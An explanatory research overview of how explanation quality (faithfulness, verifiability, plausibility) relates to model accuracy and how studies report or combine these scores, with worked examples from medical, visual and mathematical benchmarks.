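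Explanation quality is logically independent of accuracy, since an explanation can be faithful, informative or true even when the answer is wrong. An exception is an explanation whose premises are true and establish the answer, because the answer must then be correct. Checking for both properties therefore also checks the answer.

Ye and Durrett used the factuality of explanations to correct InstructGPT's answers. They went through its five most likely answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% without using information about which answers were right.

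Exact checking isn't possible for most questions. For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett instead measured how many of an explanation's words appeared in the first sentence of the pair, and trained a small model to combine this score with InstructGPT's probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 65.4% when they adjusted the probabilities without the explanation score. The gain is small, but word overlap is a very crude test of whether an explanation is true.

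### Right answers with faulty reasons in medicine

A model can give false reasons and still answer correctly. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides an early medical example. It tested GPT-4 with vision, a now-outdated model that accepts images, on 207 diagnostic quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up and 95.2% for those who could.

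The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to a diagnosis. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, checked these three parts against the journal's explanations. They found a flaw in at least one part for 35.5% of the correct answers, or about 60 of 169. The image description was faulty in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't realise that two pictures of skin lesions, taken from different angles, showed the same disease.

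The exact rate is uncertain because only one physician rated each case in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician rate 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47). Physicians who scored higher when they took the quizzes also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. These flaws are errors of fact or logic. A wrong image description may mean that the model relied on something else to reach its diagnosis, but the study didn't test this.

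*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a more recent benchmark of 500 questions from ten areas of medicine, with reasoning written by experts. A language model can compare another model's reasoning with the experts'. The published version describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, and another in which Llama 3.3 70B reasoned partly correctly but answered wrongly. These cases show that newer models can still get an answer right for bad reasons, but they don't show how often this happens.

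### Logical independence and correlation

Explanation quality is logically separate from accuracy, except when an explanation gives true reasons that establish the answer, since the answer must then be correct. FaithCoT-Bench contains at least 185 chains of thought for each combination of correct or incorrect answer and faithful or unfaithful explanation, so whether an answer is correct doesn't settle whether its explanation is faithful.

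The correlation between explanation scores and accuracy varies across studies. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between accuracy and whether explanations are sufficient, while Siegel and colleagues found that more accurate models were better at mentioning the words that changed their answers. The relationship also appears positive with human labels, negative with step removal, and weak or absent with RFEval. Even with one model and one measure, the correlation Ye and Durrett found fell from 0.79 to 0.29 when the explanation came before the answer. A correlation found with one measure on one task is therefore a poor basis for predicting the correlation with another measure.

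## Reporting and combining explanation scores with accuracy

The link between explanation scores and accuracy varies so much that neither can replace the other, so a comparison of models needs both. Researchers report the two side by side, score explanations of right and wrong answers separately, or combine everything into one number, and this choice can change which model looks better.

### Two scores side by side

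Chen and colleagues recommend reporting REV together with accuracy, and many papers report other explanation scores that way. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) does so for models that answer questions about images. It compares a model trained only on VCR, a set of questions about film scenes, with one trained on three datasets. People rated the explanations.

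| Training data | Accuracy on VCR | Explanation score on VCR |
|---|---|---|
| VCR only | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Three datasets | 62.0 | 77.3 |

With the extra data, accuracy fell by 9 points and the explanation score rose by 8, so the average of the two scores barely changed, from 70.1 to 69.7.

A second score can also distinguish models with the same accuracy. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 chains of thought per question from nine open models. They took the 10% in which each model was most confident and had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of these for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factuality. Two models each solved 63.6% of a set of competition problems, but their reasoning scored 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100. But the judge also saw the correct answer, so its ratings may partly reflect accuracy. "Faithfulness" here means that the text is consistent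 and takes no hidden shortcuts, which the judge has to assess from the text alone.

Two averages still don't show how often good explanations accompany right answers. Both of these invented models have 80% accuracy and 60% faithful explanations:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, faithful | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong, faithful | 0 | 20 |
| Correct, unfaithful | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 20 | 0 |

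Only the full table shows how faithfulness relates to correctness in each model. Model C's answers are always right when its explanations are faithful. Model D's answers are right in 67% of such cases (40 of 60), and always right when its explanations are unfaithful. Using faithfulness as a sign of correctness would therefore work well for C but badly for D. A developer might prefer D, because its explanations give the true reason for all 20 of its mistakes, while C's do so for none.

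### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Some researchers score only the explanations of correct answers. *NLX-GPT* (2022) and *Uni-NLX* (2023), which also deal with questions about images, call this the "filtered" setting and report "unfiltered" scores for all answers as well. Filtering makes sense when the reference explanations support only the correct answer, since an explanation of a different answer can't match them.

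But filtering out incorrect answers means that models are scored on different questions. Suppose two models each give good explanations for 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. With 50 questions of each kind, a model that answers everything correctly gets a filtered score of 60%, while one that answers only the easy questions correctly gets 80%. The less accurate model looks better at explaining because the filter removed its hard questions.

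In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) shuffled the questions and, for each model, took the first 300 it answered correctly. This increased the overlap between the models' samples but didn't make them the same. They decided against using only questions that every model had answered correctly, because the weakest model would then determine which questions were used and future models might fail some of them.

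Reporting separate scores for right and wrong answers keeps the explanations that filtering by correctness would discard. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models looked for defects in the reasoning of nemotron-3-super, which solved 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The panel found 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects it considered fatal, the figures were 0.17 and 2.31. The wrong answers probably came mostly from the hardest problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

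The count for right answers also needs care, because many defects don't affect the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions with a correct answer and at least one error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a miscalculation that couldn't change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

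For a yes-or-no measure such as "faithful", the full table can be rebuilt from accuracy and the separate scores for right and wrong answers. Model C's 80% accuracy, with faithful explanations for 75% of right answers and 0% of wrong ones, gives all four of its counts. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports the four groups directly. Training on rationales raised the share of cases with both a valid rationale and a correct prediction from 32.9% to 58.9%, averaged over four models. The difference in rationale quality between correct and incorrect predictions varied from model to model, so the paper concludes that rationale quality and correctness aren't always closely aligned.

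### Multiplying the scores

A leaderboard needs a single order, which a table of four groups doesn't provide. Kayser and colleagues therefore multiply a task score by an explanation score:

S_O = S_T × S_E

S_T is usually accuracy. S_E is the average rating of explanations for correct answers only. People judged whether each explanation justified the answer, and their replies counted as 1 (yes), 2/3 (weak yes), 1/3 (weak no) or 0 (no).

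If a model answers n of N questions correctly, its accuracy is n/N, and S_E is the sum of the ratings of its explanations for those n answers, divided by n. The product of accuracy and S_E is that sum divided by N, which is the average rating over all questions when every explanation of a wrong answer counts as zero.

Kayser and colleagues multiply the explanation score by the task score to stop a model from ranking first with a few good explanations while doing the task poorly. On VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs, the model RVT had better explanations than PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4) but a lower task score (68.6 against 76.4), so PJ-X has the higher product, 49.9 to 46.0.

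The zeros are also the formula's main weakness. Kayser and colleagues say that treating every explanation of a wrong answer as false is a simplification. It may be acceptable if "good" means "justifies the correct answer", but it doesn't suit faithfulness. With S_E as the share of faithful explanations among correct answers, model C's product is 0.60 and model D's is 0.40. The formula gives D no credit for explaining its 20 mistakes faithfully.

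### The harmonic mean

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F). They start with the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement between the two:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

Over a common denominator, the top becomes (P + F)² − (P − F)², which is 4PF, so the formula reduces to the harmonic mean:

T = 2PF / (P + F)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. A model with a plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.1 has an average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

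LExT doesn't include accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the medical model MMed-Llama3 has a listed accuracy of 80% and a LExT score of 0.52. The general-purpose model Gemma has a listed accuracy of 66% and a LExT score of 0.69. Choosing between them by LExT alone would therefore favor Gemma, the less accurate model.

The final score also hides a problem with one of its parts, plausibility, half of which is nearly constant. Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness is mainly similarity to an expert's explanation. Consistency is one minus the variance of such similarities when the model answers the same question several times or answers reworded versions of it. That variance is always small, and every model's consistency was between 0.96 and 1.00. As a result, Phi 3.5 scored 0.63 for plausibility on PubMedQA despite scoring only 0.27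 for correctness.

*RealGuard* (2026), which concerns models that screen interactions with language models, includes correctness in a harmonic mean. The mean combines how well an evaluator can recover the correct label from the explanation with the percentage of explanations the evaluator finds acceptable.

Two more invented models show how much the choice of formula matters:

| | Accuracy | Explanation score | Average | Product | Harmonic mean |
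|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Model F | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

E scores higher on accuracy and on the average, the two tie on the product, and F has the higher harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is twice the product divided by the sum, so when the products are equal, the smaller sum gives the higher result (1.35 for F against 1.40 for E).

If the explanation score covers only correct answers, both models give a right answer with a good explanation 45 times in 100. Few people choosing a model for medical advice would consider them equal, though, because 10 of E's other 55 answers are wrong, compared with 40 of F's. The rest are right answers with poor explanations, 45 from E and 15 from F.

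### Minimum scores

Another option is to require a minimum on each score, so that a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in the other. The result depends on the minimums chosen. If a buyer requires 0.80 for accuracy and 0.50 for explanations, E passes and F fails. Requiring 0.60 for both reverses the result, and at 0.70 for both, neither passes. Whether a score close to the minimum passes can also depend on chance. If E's 0.50 came from 100 explanations, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.60.

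Dhaini and colleagues counted the top quarter of explanations as faithful. A relative cut-off like this passes a quarter of the explanations even if all of them are bad.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) tests models on questions about what people think and know, and counts a response only if it is in a valid format and has both the right answer and the right reason. Two models, Jev and Luna, scored 78.2% and 77.6%. But 7.5% of Jev's responses were invalid or failed, compared with less than 0.1% of Luna's. By subtraction, Jev chose a wrong answer or reason in about 14% of cases and Luna in about 22%. Correcting the output format might fix many of Jev's failures, but it wouldn't help Luna.

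### Reading high and low scores together

A model's profile across several measures says more than any combined score. These are some common patterns and their likeliest interpretations:

| Accuracy | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Verifiability | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Unclear | Low | The model is usually right but mostly restates its answers, so readers have to rely on its track record. |
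| High | High | Low | High | The explanations are good arguments for checking answers but poor evidence of why the model gave them. |
| High | High | High | Low | The model gives its real reasons, but its readers can't check them, perhaps because they lack the expertise. |
| High | High | Low | Low | The model defends right and wrong answers about equally well, so its few mistakes are hard to spot. |
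| Low | High | High | High | The model is often wrong, but readers can see its mistakes and developers can trace them. |
| Low | High | Low | Low | The model is often wrong and gives convincing reasons that didn't produce its answers. |

Whether an explanation score is high or low depends on the measure's baseline. A REV score of 0 means that a rationale adds nothing to a restatement, while a rater who learns nothing from explanations gets 0.5 on v_bal, the verifiability score used by Zhu and colleagues. Ignoring these baselines distorts any formula that combines explanation scores with accuracy. On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B had 78% accuracy and a v_bal of 0.804, and DeepSeek-V3 had 96% and 0.569. Multiplying the raw scores gives 0.63 and 0.55. If v_bal is first rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, the products are 0.47 and 0.13, and the gap between the models grows from 0.08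 to 0.34.

The table gives averages, and single answers can look different. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) scores both the answer and the steps of a calculation. One response had a mistake only in the last step, so it scored 0 for the answer and 5/6 for the steps. Another had 26,047 where the correct number was 25,913. The next step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number calculated from that figure, so the answer was still −69, which was correct. This response scored 1 for the answer and 0.6 for the steps. Someone checking only the answers would not see that the first response was nearly all correct or that the second contained a mistake.

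### One explanation, two readers

No single score for an explanation can be right for both developers and users when the explanation helps one and harms the other. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that moving air stops food from rotting, so it recommends keeping mushrooms on a windowsill and gives that reason. The explanation is faithful, so a developer learns which false link to correct and can check whether it also affects answers about berries or bread. But a user who finds the reason convincing puts the mushrooms on the windowsill, where they spoil.

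If a note in the prompt had produced the answer instead, the explanation would have misled the developer too. If the answer had come from the premise that mushrooms need light, and the explanation had stated that premise, both readers would have benefited, because the user could have spotted the error.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. In its example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth something in between, such as 0.5. The doctor should then do the biopsy if the probability of disease is above 50%. An explanation that correctly raises the doctor's estimate from 20% to 40% is worth nothing here because it doesn't change the decision. If skipping the biopsy were worth only 0.3, the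 same explanation would change the decision.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the most that any explanation could achieve, by comparing an ideal decision-maker who uses all the patient's information with one who knows only how common the disease is. With hospital records and chest X-rays, the gain was about 0.12, or roughly 25%. There is little reason to test explanations for a decision where the possible gain is small, and even where it is large, researchers still need an experiment to find out whether real doctors benefit. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions with AI.

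### Choosing measures by purpose

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investment experience what makes an explanation good for different purposes. Participants rated 12 qualities from 1 to 5, and the table shows four of them. Only the experts gave ratings for model improvement.

| Quality | Improving a model | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision |
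|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4.61 | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Stable for similar cases | 4.27 | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.06 | 4.31 |

Completeness varies most, which makes sense because an auditor needs to know every influence, while someone making a decision may need only a few relevant facts. The ratings are opinions that predate today's chatbots, and they don't show what works. They also don't settle how much an explanation should add. Novelty had the lowest overall rating, but it covered only new or surprising information, whereas REV also counts familiar facts that the question left out.

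Developers debugging a model usually know the correct answers to their test questions, so they can already tell which answers are wrong and need explanations to show why. The most relevant score is faithfulness on wrong answers, together with tests that change the question to confirm the stated cause. Simulatability helps to show whether the same fault will affect other questions. A high plausibility score is of little use and may make a false lead more attractive.

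**Auditing.** An auditor has to examine right answers as well as wrong ones, because a bank's model can make a sensible loan decision for an illegal reason. The most useful tests change specific things that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's sex, and check whether the explanation mentions any effect on the decision. An average over thousands of harmless questions could hide a serious omission. Because faithfulness measures often disagree, the auditor should use more than one and report the conflicts.

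To decide whether to accept an answer, a user needs to know how often the model is right on similar questions and whether its explanations help people catch mistakes. Accuracy and verifiability measure these most directly. Informativeness helps only if the added information is true or easy to check. Faithfulness matters most when the explanation is about the model itself, as when a rejected applicant asks what to change. Liao and colleagues point out that simulatability tests don't capture whether an explanation conveys uncertainty. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether the model's prediction is uncertain.

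### One score or several

Some tasks require a single score, such as ranking models on a leaderboard or automatically choosing which of two versions to keep during training. Kayser and colleagues needed one to choose their training settings. Having people rate the explanations from every possible setting would have cost too much, so they used a harmonic mean of automatic scores that compare explanations with human ones. This was practical, but none of the automatic scores they tested correlated with human ratings above 0.29 across all their datasets.

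A combined score also determines how much lost accuracy a better explanation score can offset. Near model E's scores of 0.90 for accuracy and 0.50 for explanations, one extra point on explanations raises the product as much as 1.8 extra points of accuracy would, and raises the harmonic mean as much as 3.2 would. Training on a combined score would favor these trade-offs even though nobody had decided they were acceptable.

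Overlapping ratings also distort the weights. Pathak and colleagues weight four ratings equally, but three of them (faithfulness, coherence and usefulness) correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. These three seem to measure much the same thing, which therefore gets about three-quarters of the weight, while factuality gets the rest. Removing any one of the three hardly changed the results, as expected if they overlap.

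Published comparisons should therefore report the scores separately, ideally with the full table of right and wrong answers. A combined score can be added for ranking, along with its formula and the reason for its weights. For training, improving one score while holding the others above set minimums is often safer, because it makes the trade-off a deliberate choice. Training on the product of the scores is particularly risky for faithfulness, because every explanation of a wrong answer gets a zero and the model gains nothing by explaining its mistakes honestly.
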